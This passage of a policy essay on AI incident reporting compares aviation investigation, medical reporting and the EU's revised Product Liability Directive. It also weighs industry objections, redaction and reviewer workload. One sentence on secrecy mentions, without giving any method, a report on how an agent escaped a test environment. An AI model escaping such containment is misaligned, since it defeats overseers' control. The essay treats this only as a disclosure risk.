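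The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber death in Tempe, also investigates aviation accidents. Flight recorders preserve much of the evidence, and federal law keeps the board's conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. This greatly reduces the conflict between candour and liability, and an AI investigation agency could copy the arrangement without giving companies immunity.

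The comparison with aviation works well for AI agents and robotaxis, whose operators can keep detailed logs. It works less well for a sepsis model, because a doctor who receives a falsely reassuring score usually doesn't know that anything went wrong, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain does. Even in aviation, voluntary reports can't measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of pilots report it.

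Medicine is therefore a better guide to what would happen with hospital models. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Mandatory reporting has also been inadequate. The hospitals in the federal inspector general's study never recorded many harms, and they failed to report most of the recorded harms that the rules covered. A reporting duty without routine checks would probably have the same result.

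### What the EU's new liability rules change

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose evidence they would not volunteer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

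The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

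The court presumes causation if it has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect. It can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the parents of the child with missed pneumonia brought such a claim, they might obtain the X-ray model's test results and a description of its training images, which few families could get before. If the manufacturer withheld them, the parents could rely on the presumption that the model was defective. They would still have to address the doctor's role, perhaps by showing that a correct result would probably have kept the child in hospital.

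The parents would not have to show that a distribution shift caused the model's error, since liability depends on whether a defect caused the injury. The directive could therefore lead to more compensation without documenting many more generalization failures. A presumption reduces the need to find the cause, because the parents can win without anyone examining the training data. The disclosure orders are more likely to add to the public record, but courts may keep the most informative documents confidential.

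The rules also leave out many of the harms discussed so far. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as a more expensive loan. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under them. Because the rules apply only to newly marketed products, the first informative judgments may be years away. But the directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and a database could collect these.

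### Costs and objections

Industry groups object to the burden. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said SB 53's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens", in a statement quoted by Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because deciding whether something "materially increased catastrophic risk" takes much more judgment than deciding whether somebody has died. The objection about burden is weaker for SB 53, because few companies can afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover. It is stronger for routine validation, which thousands of hospitals and lenders would have to carry out.

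Some people who don't want heavy regulation still support disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Regulators can limit the burden by requiring validation only where a model's errors could cause serious harm, and by having vendors build the calculation into their software.

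Secrecy is sometimes justified. A report that explains exactly how an agent escaped a test environment could help someone reproduce the escape, and medical records contain private information. These are good reasons to delay publication or remove details, but not to keep the type of failure secret. SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years. Lawmakers could apply the same conditions to incident reports.

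A duty to report near misses could overwhelm regulators with trivial events. The US vehicle regulator expects about 9,100 crash reports a year and allows 15 minutes for most of them. At that pace, reviewing all of them would take around 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year. If one report in 100 needed a 200-hour investigation (an invented figure), those investigations would take another 18,000 hours, or a year's work for about nine people. An agency with money for only one reviewer could explain very few of the events in its database.

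Regulators can reduce the work of reporting by asking for less information about minor events. Companies could report serious incidents individually and minor near misses as monthly totals, with full logs for a random sample of the near misses. The totals would show whether a problem was growing, and the sample could help investigators find causes that the companies had not recognised. Regulators would miss failures that looked routine if they collected only the reports companies considered important.
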